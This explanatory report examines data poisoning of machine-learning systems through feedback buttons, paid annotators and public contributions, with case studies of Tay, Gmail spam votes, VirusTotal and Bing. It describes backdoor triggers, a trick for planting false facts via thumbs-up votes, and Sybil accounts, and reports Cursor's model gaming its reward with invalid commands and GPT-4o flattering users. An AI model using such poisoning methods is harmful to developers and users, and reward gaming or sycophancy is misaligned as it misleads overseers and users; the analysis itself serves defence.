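# Poisoning machine-learning systems through user feedback, crowdworkers and public contributions

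## How data from users and paid workers reaches a model

Machine-learning systems learn from examples, many of which people supply. Chatbot companies put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, train later versions on users' conversations, and pay contractors to rate answers. Volunteers read sentences aloud for public speech datasets. A contributor is anyone who supplies data through an interface meant for that purpose. Some contributors submit data in order to change what the model learns, which researchers call data poisoning. They can do this without breaking into anything, using the same form, button or microphone as everyone else. The number of contributors an attacker has to control to shift the model's behaviour matters most in practice, and it depends partly on how the data reaches the model.

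An attacker may want to make a model perform worse for everybody. A targeted attack instead changes one thing, such as adding a false fact or an unsafe coding habit, and leaves the rest of the model as it was. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) tried to make a language model accept an invented 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500. A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen word or pattern, called the trigger. In Rando and Tramèr (2023), *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, the trigger was the word "SUDO", and the attacker wanted a model that behaves safely until someone adds that word to a harmful request. NIST, the US standards institute, calls these three kinds of attack availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning in the 2023 edition of its taxonomy.

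Ordinary quality tests tend to reveal general damage to a model, but they may miss a targeted change or a backdoor. When Rando and Tramèr altered a tenth of the training examples for one model, its accuracy on normal inputs held up.

### The steps of training

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text. They then apply supervised fine-tuning, training the model on prompts paired with good answers so that it learns to reply as an assistant. People write some of those answers and existing models write others, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

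The next stage uses preference data, which are records of which of two model answers a person judged better. Developers use these records to train a second model, the reward model, to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Annotators label nothing at this stage. Rando and Tramèr note that a false label therefore changes what users see only if its influence lasts through both rounds of training.

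Two newer methods do not use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) tunes the language model directly on the preference pairs. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs no pairs and uses binary feedback, which is a single vote approving or disapproving of one answer. It makes approved answers more probable and disapproved ones less probable.

### Paid annotation

OpenAI's Project Lily is a current example. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports from leaked documents that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique generated answers. The contractor controls the rating and critique, while the prompt comes from a user and the answers come from the model.

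Other projects give the worker more control over the data. In the public preference dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, a single annotator wrote the prompt and ranked the two answers, and nobody else labelled that item. An annotator who writes the prompt can put a backdoor trigger in it. Rando and Tramèr suggest having different people do the writing and the ranking, and add that Anthropic's researchers did not explore this because one annotator per prompt had given good results. Google's reviewers suggest better responses to users' chats, so they control the text of an answer as well as the judgement on it.

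Other contractors do most of the checking. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes OpenAI projects that can include more than 10,000 contractors, some of whom review the others' work. These reviewers mainly look for colleagues who use a chatbot to do the work. Under their instructions, they may not use AI-detection software, which is described as unreliable, and must judge the overall pattern of someone's work, looking for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast completion. A rater who reads each answer carefully and deliberately picks the worse one would show neither sign.

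Paid labels usually take a while to affect the models the public uses. According to Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, most language-model providers train on fixed datasets or paid labels and release a new model every few months. Cursor is a competitor, but its description fits how often providers release named models.

### Feedback buttons

A person who clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button controls the prompt and the vote, but the model writes the answer. According to Hilel and colleagues, developers had regarded user feedback as safe partly because of this restriction, and also because they hoped many honest votes would outweigh a few bad ones and believed preference tuning changes tone more than knowledge. But a user can get around the restriction by telling the model to choose at random between two sentences the user has supplied, one of them false, and then voting for the false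 one whenever it comes up.

Votes from users have helped train a very widely used model. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon found the model excessively flattering, and OpenAI concluded that the new signal had probably contributed, along with other changes. This can happen without an attack, because ordinary people sometimes approve of agreeable answers.

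The checks that OpenAI described at the time applied to the finished model. Staff ran test sets for ability and safety, experts tried the model by hand, and a small share of users received it in a trial. During the trial, OpenAI measured the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, among other things. The same kind of vote was therefore used both to train the model and to judge whether the training had worked, so dishonest voters could distort both.

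As for delay, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024, or one every two to three months. It reversed the April update much more quickly. The company completed that rollout on a Friday and began restoring the previous version on the Monday, which took about 24 hours.

### Learning from live use

Some systems collect feedback without a rating button by treating what people do with an output as a sign of its quality. Continually updating a model from such data is called online learning. The best-known failure linked to this kind of system is Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that the company withdrew within a day of its release in March 2016.

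Cursor's coding model Composer works this way now. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a loop with four steps:

- Cursor serves the current version of the model and collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' interactions with it.
- Software turns the users' responses into reward signals.
- The training program adjusts the model's weights.
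- Cursor runs the new version against its test suites and, if nothing has become significantly worse, releases it.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor has a second model, Tab, which suggests the next edit as a programmer types and learns from which suggestions users accept or reject. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of it and gather the data for the next step.

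Here the contributor controls the request, the surrounding code and the reaction, which may be to keep an edit, undo it or send an annoyed follow-up. No one reviews each reaction, so the main safeguard is automated testing before release. These tests are designed to detect a general decline, and a narrow change could pass them. However, the model learns only from large batches, which dilutes any one user's influence, and a company that releases several versions a day can replace a bad one the same day.

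The rules that turn behaviour into reward can have gaps even without an attacker. Cursor's engineers at first discarded examples in which their Composer model issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a bad score. The engineers found the fault and began counting those examples as failures, but an attacker who found a similar gap would have no reason to report it.

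### Open contributions

Mozilla's Common Voice is a public collection of recorded speech for training systems that recognise or produce speech. Volunteers record themselves reading sentences that the site supplies, so they control the recording but not the sentence they are asked to read. Other volunteers validate the clips, each casting one vote on whether a clip matches its text.

A copy of the project's documentation at Ecosyste.ms defines a validated clip as one with at least two votes and more approvals than rejections, so two approving votes can be enough. Mozilla's *Release live* (2025) lists 38,932 hours of read speech in the version of 17 December 2025, of which 25,886 hours were validated and about a third were not. Mozilla lists validated and invalidated clips in separate files, and whoever downloads the dataset decides which to train on.

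Mozilla publishes a new version of the collection every three months. A clip recorded on 18 September, the day after one version came out, had to wait about 13 weeks for the next one in December. Mozilla doesn't control how much longer the clip takes to reach a model, because people who download the collection train their models when they like. They may also keep an old copy long after Mozilla has corrected the original.

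### What providers state about consumer conversations

User feedback and data from live use can reach a model only where the provider's terms allow training on user data. The three large chatbot companies all allow it for consumer accounts, but they differ in whether it is on by default and in how they treat votes.

OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (13 March 2026). It excludes temporary chats, and it does not train on data from business customers or its API unless the customer opts in. The help-centre version of that page adds that if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation attached to that vote.

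Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed its default for training on consumer chats in 2025. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, dates the new terms to 29 August, with effect from 25 September. Before then, Anthropic trained on chats only if the user had switched the setting on. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* now describes the use of chats as something the user chooses to allow, which is gentler wording than Wheeler's "opt-out". Incognito chats are excluded. When a user votes on a response, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train on it.

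Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) permits the company to train generative models on a user's activity while a setting named Keep Activity is on. If a user turns the setting off and then submits feedback, Google may collect up to the last 24 hours of that person's chats as context and use them, with the feedback, to improve its services. Specially trained teams review such feedback. OpenAI and Anthropic do not describe an equivalent human review of every vote.

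These published terms allow a company to train on votes, but the company can still discard most of them or give them little weight, and the terms include no figures for either. Under these terms, an attacker needs only an ordinary consumer account to put a prompt, an answer and a vote where a training program may pick them up.

### Accounts, caps and removal

An attacker who plants pages for a web crawler, the software that gathers text from public sites for pretraining, can write anything at any length and needs no relationship with the company that collects it. An interface limits the form of a contribution, sometimes to a single click of approval or disapproval. It also normally records the account behind each contribution, so the operator can cap how much one account counts or remove everything it has sent.

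An attacker can get around a per-account cap by opening Sybil accounts, which are multiple accounts that one party controls and presents as independent people. If an operator counts at most ten votes per account, an attacker who needs 250 votes needs 25 accounts. Collusion has a similar effect, but it involves real people who coordinate their answers while appearing independent. A per-account cap does not detect Sybil accounts or collusion.

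Some systems only loosely link data to accounts. Common Voice does not require an account, according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance, although each clip in the English dataset carries a hashed user ID, a scrambled code that lets people who use the data find the same contributor's other clips. Privacy measures can also weaken the link. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, and Google keeps reviewed feedback disconnected from the Google account. These protections are sensible, but an operator who wants to cap or remove votes by account has to do so before that separation or keep a coded identifier afterwards.

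Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that when a Claude user withdraws permission to train on their chats, the company stops using the stored chats in future training, but the data remains in models that it has already trained or begun to train. Deleting poisoned data would likewise protect only future models, and the developer would have to retrain the current model or return to an earlier version.

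### Careless, strategic and malicious contributors

Bad data can come from careless or strategic contributors as well as malicious ones. A careless contributor answers without paying attention or hands the task to a chatbot. A strategic contributor exaggerates an honest opinion to gain more influence. For example, someone who mildly prefers short answers might give every long one the lowest possible score. A malicious contributor submits answers they believe are wrong, to make the model worse or change it in a chosen way.

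Suppose a worker compares a long, correct answer with a short one that contains an error, and marks the short one as better. The record is the same whether the worker was careless and chose at random, was strategic and thought the long answer somewhat better but voted against its length, or was malicious and wanted the error to win.

More records help only up to a point. A worker who chooses at random between two answers will pick the better one about half the time, and so will a saboteur who deliberately answers half the items wrongly. The difference is in where the errors fall, because the saboteur can concentrate them on one topic while random errors scatter. Honest disagreement also makes sabotage harder to identify. A reward model that Rando and Tramèr trained on unaltered labels disagreed with 27% of the human choices in a clean test set. Agreement between workers is weak evidence of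 collusion, since two careless people who consult the same chatbot may match each other as closely as two who collude.

One person can also belong to more than one group. A contractor who had worked on models for several AI companies told Cox that they either "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly" or deliberately choose the worst output. This is a single anonymous account, and it contains no evidence that any model changed as a result. In the fuller quotation in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, the contractor was unsure how much difference the bad ratings made, because hundreds of other people were also rating.

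## Microsoft's Tay chatbot in March 2016

Within hours of its launch on 23 March 2016, Tay was posting racist and antisemitic messages on Twitter. Writers on data poisoning often use the case as an example. A memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS, 2026) lists Tay first among its real-world cases, and *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?*, a textbook chapter from eCampusOntario, says that malicious users manipulated its learning process. Users certainly got Tay to produce offensive text, but it is much less certain that they did so by changing what it had learned, and Microsoft's public account does not settle the matter.

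### Sixteen hours online

Microsoft's research and Bing search teams built Tay to chat in the style of a 19-year-old American woman, for an audience aged 18 to 24. People could talk to it on Twitter and on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), Microsoft had trained it on anonymised public data and on material written by professional comedians.

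The most detailed outside timeline comes from Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog whose author traced the attack through tweets and message-board threads. Together with press reports, it gives this sequence:

- On the morning of Wednesday 23 March, Microsoft launched Tay.
- At 11:00, users of /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, started their first thread about Tay. They began sending it provocative messages.
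- At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat whatever he told it to if he first wrote "repeat after me".
- At 16:55, someone posted instructions for the command on /pol/, with an example to show that it worked.
- By Thursday 24 March, Microsoft had taken Tay offline. A farewell tweet that Snopes (2016) reproduces, with that date, begins "c u soon humans need sleep now".
- On Friday 25 March, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, published an apology.

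The blog gives no time zone for the 4chan posts, so how long the instructions circulated before the shutdown is unclear. Reports differ on whether Tay went offline late on Wednesday or on Thursday, perhaps also because of unstated time zones.

Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, by New America's count, or about 100 a minute, far too many for staff to read before they went out. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) gives a figure of more than 95,000 and describes a "troubling percentage" of the messages as abusive, without giving the number. Microsoft deleted many of the worst tweets, so later writers have relied heavily on screenshots that people took because the tweets were shocking.

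Tay returned to Twitter once, briefly. It posted about smoking drugs in front of the police and then malfunctioned, according to a Guardian report, one of 28 collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6*. Microsoft took it offline again.

### Microsoft's explanation

In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Lee wrote that in preparing Tay, the team had "planned and implemented a lot of filtering", carried out extensive studies with diverse groups of users, and stress-tested the bot under various conditions. He did not say how many people took part or whether any of them had tried to make the bot offensive.

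Some of Tay's filtering was visible to outsiders, such as its prepared replies about the death of Eric Garner, whom a police officer had put in a chokehold in 2014, and about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the games industry. But Spokane Public Radio (2016) reported that Tay apparently did not block words such as "Hitler" or "genocide", which chatbot makers usually block. The filters seem to have covered a list of sensitive topics but not ordinary offensive language.

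Lee wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" about this one, and that staff were working to fix the vulnerability. He did not identify the vulnerability or the people. PCWorld noted at the time that Lee had not explained how the attack worked, and said many people believed Tay had learned the phrases it repeated.

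Microsoft had given two other explanations the day before. "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate," the company told Business Insider, in a statement that Fortune (2016) also carried. In a statement in eWeek's *Microsoft ‘Deeply Sorry’ for Tay’s Twitter Rants* (2016), it instead blamed a coordinated effort to "abuse Tay's commenting skills". The company thus mentioned learning first, then described an attack on a feature or a flaw in the eWeek statement and Lee's post. Lee did add that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people", but he was writing about AI in general. A single flaw that engineers can fix sounds more like a leftover command than a corrupted dataset, though Lee could have used the same word for a missing filter on training data.

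### Echoing on command

The simplest explanation for the offensive tweets is that Tay copied them. A user wrote "repeat after me" followed by a slur, and a fixed rule posted the slur under Tay's name, which required no change to the model.

There is good evidence that Tay echoed users. The instructions on 4chan point to it, and Exploring Possibility Space reproduces exchanges in which the command comes directly before the offensive tweet. James Vincent of The Verge looked through Tay's tweets and concluded that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had written (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). Other reporters differed on how many. The Guardian wrote that Tay was only repeating people "in most cases", while Business Insider attributed some, but not all, of the offensive tweets to the command.

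Screenshots cannot establish the proportion, because anyone who posted one could have cropped out the command. The blog raised this problem with the screenshots in Business Insider's article, which seemed to come from the trolls' own posts rather than the original Twitter threads.

He also guessed that developers might have used the command for testing and forgotten to remove it, though he acknowledged that he had no access to Tay's code. One of his readers recalled similar features in the scripted chatbots of the late 1990s.

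Attackers embarrassed Microsoft by getting Tay to repeat their words from its public account. This was not data poisoning, because an unrelated user who asked Tay a question a minute later would have received the same answer as before.

### Replying to the current conversation

A chatbot's replies depend on the messages it has just received as well as on its earlier training. A hostile or leading question can therefore produce an offensive answer even if no attacker has altered the model. This is not data poisoning either, because the question's influence ends with the conversation.

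Some recorded tweets fit this explanation. When asked "Did the Holocaust happen?", Tay answered, "It was made up". People deny the Holocaust in a lot of public online text, and New America attributes such replies to word associations Tay picked up from its training material and later from users. If the association was already in the training material, Tay could have given that answer as soon as it went online.

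The most disputed tweet concerns the comedian Ricky Gervais. During an unremarkable conversation, a user asked whether Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The user had not asked Tay to repeat anything. IEEE Spectrum treats the reply as proof that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language and was repeating it unprompted. Exploring Possibility Space treats it as an ordinary mistake by a program that joins words found together in a large body of text. It suggests that a question about whether Gervais was a Christian might have produced a similar sentence with Jesus in Hitler's place.

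The blog's reading seems more likely, since the sentence is the kind of nonsense that text generators often produced at the time. IEEE Spectrum cites no earlier message from a troll making the same claim. But no one has published Tay's answer to the same question at launch, so Tay could still have learned the claim from users.

Ethics Unwrapped (2025), a University of Texas teaching project, describes another sequence, in which a user tweeted to Tay that Jews had probably carried out the 9/11 attacks and Tay soon afterwards stated this as fact. The case study does not specify whether Tay was replying to the same user. If it was, the user's message may only have shaped that reply. A statement to someone else would be better evidence that the message still influenced Tay after the conversation.

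### Lasting changes from earlier conversations

The remaining possibility is that Tay kept users' messages and that these altered its later replies to other people. This would be data poisoning if the users meant to change Tay. It would not require a modern neural network. If a program saves users' phrases and later picks its replies from them, someone can poison it by sending it a lot of abuse.

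Ftrain, a writer's website, says Tay copied pieces of users' messages into a database of stock phrases and rearranged them in replies to other users. The writer had chatted with Tay but cites no inside source for this description.

Microsoft's own publicity is the best evidence that Tay learned from users at all. "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets," the company wrote. In the longer version that IFLScience quotes, it also promised an experience "more personalized for you". A bot could become more personalized by remembering each user separately, without passing anything from one user to another. Lee also wrote in his post that Microsoft expected the AI to "get better and better" through more interaction. Microsoft didn't say in either statement how soon a conversation would have an effect. It might have saved the messages for later training, in which case the attack would have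 ended before any of them reached the model.

Later explanations often fill this gap with guesses. *Tay*, from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, says that users' tweets were "likely" added to the training data and that likes "may have" served as feedback, then concludes that the chatbot learned from the trolls' tweets.

Exploring Possibility Space also assumed this at first, stating that text from the "repeat after me" command entered Tay's language system and became available for reuse. It withdrew the claim later the same day, after a search for cases in which Tay had reused the text found none. It also noted that 4chan users had sent Tay abuse for nearly six hours before anyone found the command, without poisoning the chatbot. This counts somewhat against fast learning, but it depends on one reading of the threads, and the search took place while Microsoft was deleting tweets.

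A commenter on the blog claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay at Microsoft Research and to have left over the project's direction. The commenter said that Tay was a search engine, not AI, and that its offensive replies were like the results of someone manipulating Google. No one has verified the comment. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't settle whether Tay learned from users' messages, because a search engine can search a fixed collection of text or one that grows with each message.

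The blog also quotes a developer whose own chatbot began making racist remarks a day or two after he switched it on. He checked the logs and traced the remarks to one especially abusive person, and months later the bot still made them occasionally. This account is also an anonymous forum comment, but it describes a kind of evidence that is missing for Tay, a log that connects one contributor's messages to what the bot later told other people. Microsoft could have produced such evidence from its own logs, or by putting the same questions to copies of Tay from before and after the attack. Developers of later learning chatbots, such as Meta's BlenderBot 3, published much more about how they trained on users' messages.

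### How incident catalogues classify the case

The strongest official statement that users poisoned Tay comes from MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry has the title "Tay Poisoning" and names the attackers as "4chan Users". The entry breaks the attack into four steps:

- The attackers reached Tay through Twitter messages.
- Tay used its conversations as training data, which gave them a way in.
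- They used "repeat after me" to skew the dataset towards racist and offensive language.
- Tay then repeated such language, unprompted, to innocent users.

MITRE classifies the use of the command as data poisoning, which its *Poison Training Data* defines as modifying a model's data or labels to embed vulnerabilities in models trained on that data. This classification assumes that the text users made Tay repeat also went into its dataset, a claim that *Exploring Possibility Space* withdrew for lack of evidence.

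MITRE's entry gives four references: Microsoft's apology, the IEEE Spectrum article, the AI Incident Database, and an entry in another database of AI vulnerabilities. Microsoft's apology does not mention 4chan, the command or any change to Tay's training data, although MITRE lists Microsoft as the party that reported the incident. The IEEE Spectrum article's only evidence that Tay learned is the Gervais tweet. The AI Incident Database mainly collects published reports, including the apology and the IEEE Spectrum article. MITRE therefore had much less independent evidence than four references might suggest.

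The AI Incident Database is more cautious. Its summary describes a chatbot that Microsoft removed because of the tweets it generated, and does not mention poisoning. One of its classification schemes lists "Twitter users' input" as the data involved, which would be true under any of the explanations above. Another scheme, which software fills in automatically, differs between language versions. The English page lists the AI as the main cause and the harm as unintentional, while the Japanese page, *インシデント 6*, lists humans as the cause and the harm as intentional. A count of poisoning incidents based on these labels could include or leave out Tay depending on which page was used.

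### Whether Microsoft should have expected it

Critics faulted Tay's design before a technical explanation was available. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), published on the Thursday, called the outcome unsurprising and avoidable. Zoë Quinn, a game developer whom Tay had insulted, wrote that designers have failed if they do not ask how someone could use their product to hurt people. Caroline Sinders argued that a bot's capacity to learn racism is a design flaw.

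Lee accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack but argued that a company cannot predict every misuse "without learning from mistakes". That defence is reasonable for an unusual technical exploit but weaker for a bot released on Twitter with a prepared answer about Gamergate, since Microsoft evidently expected users to raise abusive subjects. If the command was left over from development, as Exploring Possibility Space suspected, an ordinary review before launch should have found it.

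The right precaution depends on how the attack worked. Removing the command would have stopped only the echoing. Screening users' messages before training would have helped only if Tay was training on them. Blocking outgoing tweets that contained banned words would have caught many offensive messages, whatever their origin, but it would have missed "It was made up" because each word is harmless on its own.

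Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute suggests a different kind of precaution by comparing Tay with Weathernews, a weather company that discouraged trolls by charging the public to contribute reports. Tay's attackers needed only a free Twitter account. The institute concedes that a fee might not have worked for Tay. A fee would probably also have driven away most ordinary users.

### The comparison with XiaoIce

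Lee's post says that some 40 million people were using XiaoIce, Microsoft's chatbot in China, and that its success led the company to wonder whether a similar AI would be as captivating in a "radically different cultural environment". Tay was Microsoft's first attempt to find out.

If XiaoIce learned from its users in the same way as Tay, its record would be evidence that such learning can be safe with a very large public. Lee did not say whether it did, or whether it had an equivalent of the "repeat after me" command. XiaoIce also operated where free speech is more restricted, as New America points out. The Ethics Unwrapped case study describes people confiding in XiaoIce as they would in a friend, whereas many of Tay's users were performing for an audience on Twitter and 4chan. Comparing the two bots therefore cannot show why Tay failed and XiaoIce did not.

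Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, ran from 2016 to 2019. According to IEEE Spectrum, Zo shut down conversations about politics and religion, and left if the user persisted. This restriction would have been a sensible response to any of the three mechanisms.

### How many people it took

Lee's "subset of people" could mean a dozen people or several thousand. The later accounts by MITRE, IEEE Spectrum and New America give no number either, and none uses a Microsoft source to describe Tay's learning algorithm. New America complained in 2019 that Microsoft had described even the original training material only vaguely, as "public data".

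A single person with one account could make Tay post a slur by telling it to echo one, although each further slur needed another command. The same is true of leading questions. For lasting changes, the poisoning rate, meaning the attackers' share of the training examples, can't be calculated because the number of messages they sent and the number Microsoft trained on are both missing. The 96,000 tweets are Tay's output, not its training data. Tay's follower count of more than 50,000 doesn't help either, because most followers may have been harmless or merely watching.

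Tay is better evidence about how attackers behave. People began trying to corrupt a public chatbot on the day it appeared, for amusement and without any inside knowledge. When one of them found a trick that worked, instructions appeared on a public forum about five minutes later. An operator whose system learns from the public should therefore expect a successful trick to spread to many accounts before its staff notice the first account using it.

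## Other recorded cases in spam filters, translation tools and chat assistants

Unlike Tay's attackers, who wanted to amuse themselves, spammers have money at stake. A spammer can disguise a message to get it past a filter. If the filter learns from users' reports, the spammer can also try to train it to accept such messages by marking them as "not spam".

### False "not spam" reports

Elie Bursztein, who worked on defences against abuse at Google, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to poison Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as not spam. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers hoped to shift the filter's learned boundary between spam and legitimate mail so that more of their own messages would be classified as legitimate.

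Bursztein does not say how many accounts or reports were involved, or whether any of the four attempts changed what Gmail let through. His post is good first-hand evidence that people attack a large filter through its feedback button, but not of how often they succeed. Gmail was also a difficult target because it combined a large linear classifier, a deep-learning classifier, a reputation system, and other techniques that Bursztein keeps secret. False reports that skewed one part might have left the others intact.

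He recommends three precautions against this kind of attack:

- Limit how many training examples one user or internet address can contribute, or give each further report from the same user less weight.
- Run the newly trained filter beside the old one on the same traffic and compare their decisions.
- Keep a curated set of attacks and normal messages that every new filter must classify correctly before release.

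Bursztein says limits on how often someone can test a filter are a major reason for the busy trade in accounts and internet addresses on criminal forums. A cap on votes per account would give spammers the same reason to buy more accounts.

Spammers also vote from accounts they have taken over. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large, unnamed webmail provider and found bots using such accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The researchers call this vote gaming. The false votes cause the provider to label spam as legitimate, so the internet address that sent it can keep sending for longer.

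Their detection method, which groups accounts into clusters, flagged 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts. They put its false-positive rate at 0.17% and describe it as nearly ten times as effective as earlier clustering methods, which looked for spam-sending bots. Even at that rate, a webmail service with 100 million honest accounts would wrongly flag 170,000 of them if the rate applied to all.

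The 1.1 million accounts are a total for the whole service and may have been used by many competing spammers. A single spammer may have needed far fewer to get one message reclassified as legitimate. Compromised accounts are harder to exclude than newly opened Sybil accounts because each has a real owner and an ordinary history. An operator that discards every vote from such an account may lose honest votes too.

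Neither case gives a poisoning rate. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues measured one in the laboratory in 2008, when they made a filter called SpamBayes useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. They were trying to ruin the filter, though. A spammer has to be more careful, because people may switch filters if theirs becomes unreliable.

### Crafted files sent to VirusTotal

VirusTotal is a website that scans uploaded files with many companies' antivirus products and shares suspicious files with those companies. The companies receive too many files for people to examine, so they use software to decide which are malicious and to write the detection rules, called signatures. Someone who understands this software can upload files that cause the antivirus products to block a harmless program.

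Someone poisoned Microsoft's antivirus system on 6 March 2013. Microsoft discovered this the next day, when its software began treating three harmless programs as malicious: a Brother printer installer, an Epson service program and a utility called File Scout. Jia and Batchelder (2013), in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, report that the errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected them within eight hours.

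The two Microsoft researchers explained the attack at a conference that October. Their slides, Batchelder and Jia (2013), *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, describe how it worked:

- The attacker took clean files and inserted fragments of antivirus companies' own malware signatures.
- The attacker uploaded about 300 of these files to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from.
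- Many antivirus companies passed the files on to one another and wrote signatures for them.
- Microsoft's software mistook the files for disguised malware and wrote a signature based on the clean code in them.
- That signature also matched clean code in genuine programs, so Microsoft's product blocked those as well.

The figure of 300 covers uploads from 6 March to 12 April, so the attacker may have needed somewhat fewer to cause the errors of 7 March. Batchelder took about six hours to work out that the genuine printer code resembled a file Microsoft had already ruled malicious, according to a Reuters report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?* (2015). Over the following months his team found thousands of altered files.

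A second wave of about 2,000 junk files began on 29 April and was still going on when Batchelder and Jia spoke in October. Some Microsoft signatures identified a file by a short checksum, a number calculated from the file's contents that different files can share. The attacker appeared to be looking for such matches. One junk file matched VisualBoyAdvance, a clean program, and Batchelder and Jia describe the result as "almost" a false detection. Two crafted files reached the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products, so companies that wanted a good score had a reason to detect harmless files.

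Microsoft's signatures were rules that software wrote from example files, so this case counts as data poisoning only in a broad sense. That method probably explains why a few hundred files from an anonymous source had such a large effect. Honest votes dilute false ones in a spam filter that trains on millions of votes, but Microsoft's software could write a bad rule from a small group of files, no matter how many honest files it had received.

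The companies' trust in one another's verdicts made the attack even easier. Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, had demonstrated this in 2010. Krebs on Security (2015), citing Reuters, reports that a German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky detected them as malicious. Within a week and a half, other companies had declared all ten dangerous. Kaspersky's statement in SecurityWeek puts the number of files at 20.

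After the 2013 attack, Microsoft stopped its software from counting other companies' detections as support for its own. It also replaced the weak checksum with a much stronger one, began watching for unusual incoming data, and called on companies that share files to say where they got them.

Nobody has established who carried out the attack. In 2015, Reuters cited anonymous former Kaspersky employees who said the company had tricked rivals' products into flagging good files. Kaspersky denied it, and Kaspersky Lab (2015) said an unknown source had used the same method to cause false detections in its own products in 2012. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer files, according to the copy of its report in Lincoln Daily News.

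A later VirusTotal case involved real ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes how researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. They traced it to many samples uploaded within a short time. All the samples had the same compile time (when code is turned into a runnable program), and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. The researchers concluded that someone had used a tool named metame to make altered copies of one original. Some of the copies would not run but still received the family's label.

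AVID gives neither the date nor the number of samples. McAfee's findings show that someone polluted a shared source of training data, but not that any company's detector got worse as a result. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues have since tested in the laboratory whether this kind of pollution can harm a detector. They added small malicious patterns to harmless apps, which led antivirus products to mislabel the apps, and then used the false labels to poison classifiers.

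### Bing's translation of "Daesh"

In August 2016, Microsoft's Bing translated "Daesh", an Arabic acronym for the Islamic State group, as "Saudi Arabia". Social media users spotted the error, and many Saudis called for a boycott. A Microsoft spokesperson told The Independent that the company had fixed the error within hours of learning about it (*Microsoft search engine Bing translates Isis acronym 'Daesh' to 'Saudi Arabia'*). It is unknown how long the wrong translation had been online.

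Bing once translated "Daesh", an acronym for Isis, as "Saudi Arabia". Mamdouh Najjar, Microsoft's national technology officer in Saudi Arabia, said that a translation suggested by more than 1,000 users could become the default. The Independent presents this as the cause of the error. But in International Business Times' *Microsoft slammed for Bing's translation of Isis acronym 'Daesh' to 'Saudi Arabia'*, Najjar says only that users' suggestions could have caused it, and Digital Journal treats deliberate manipulation as his speculation. An automatic translator can also make an offensive mistake without user suggestions, particularly with two terms that often appear in the same news stories. As with Tay, Microsoft's logs could show what caused the error.

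Even if nobody abused the 1,000-person rule, it shows that an attack on a service with a fixed threshold does not necessarily get harder as the service gains users. If nobody else has suggested a translation for a word, 1,000 accounts are as effective on a service with 100 million users as on one with a million. An attacker can use Sybil accounts to get around the rule, just as they can to get around a per-account cap.

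### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update made GPT‑4o excessively flattering, with no attacker involved. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on 2 May. It trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight, and one primary signal had been limiting flattery. The update added the signal from users' votes and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary signal.

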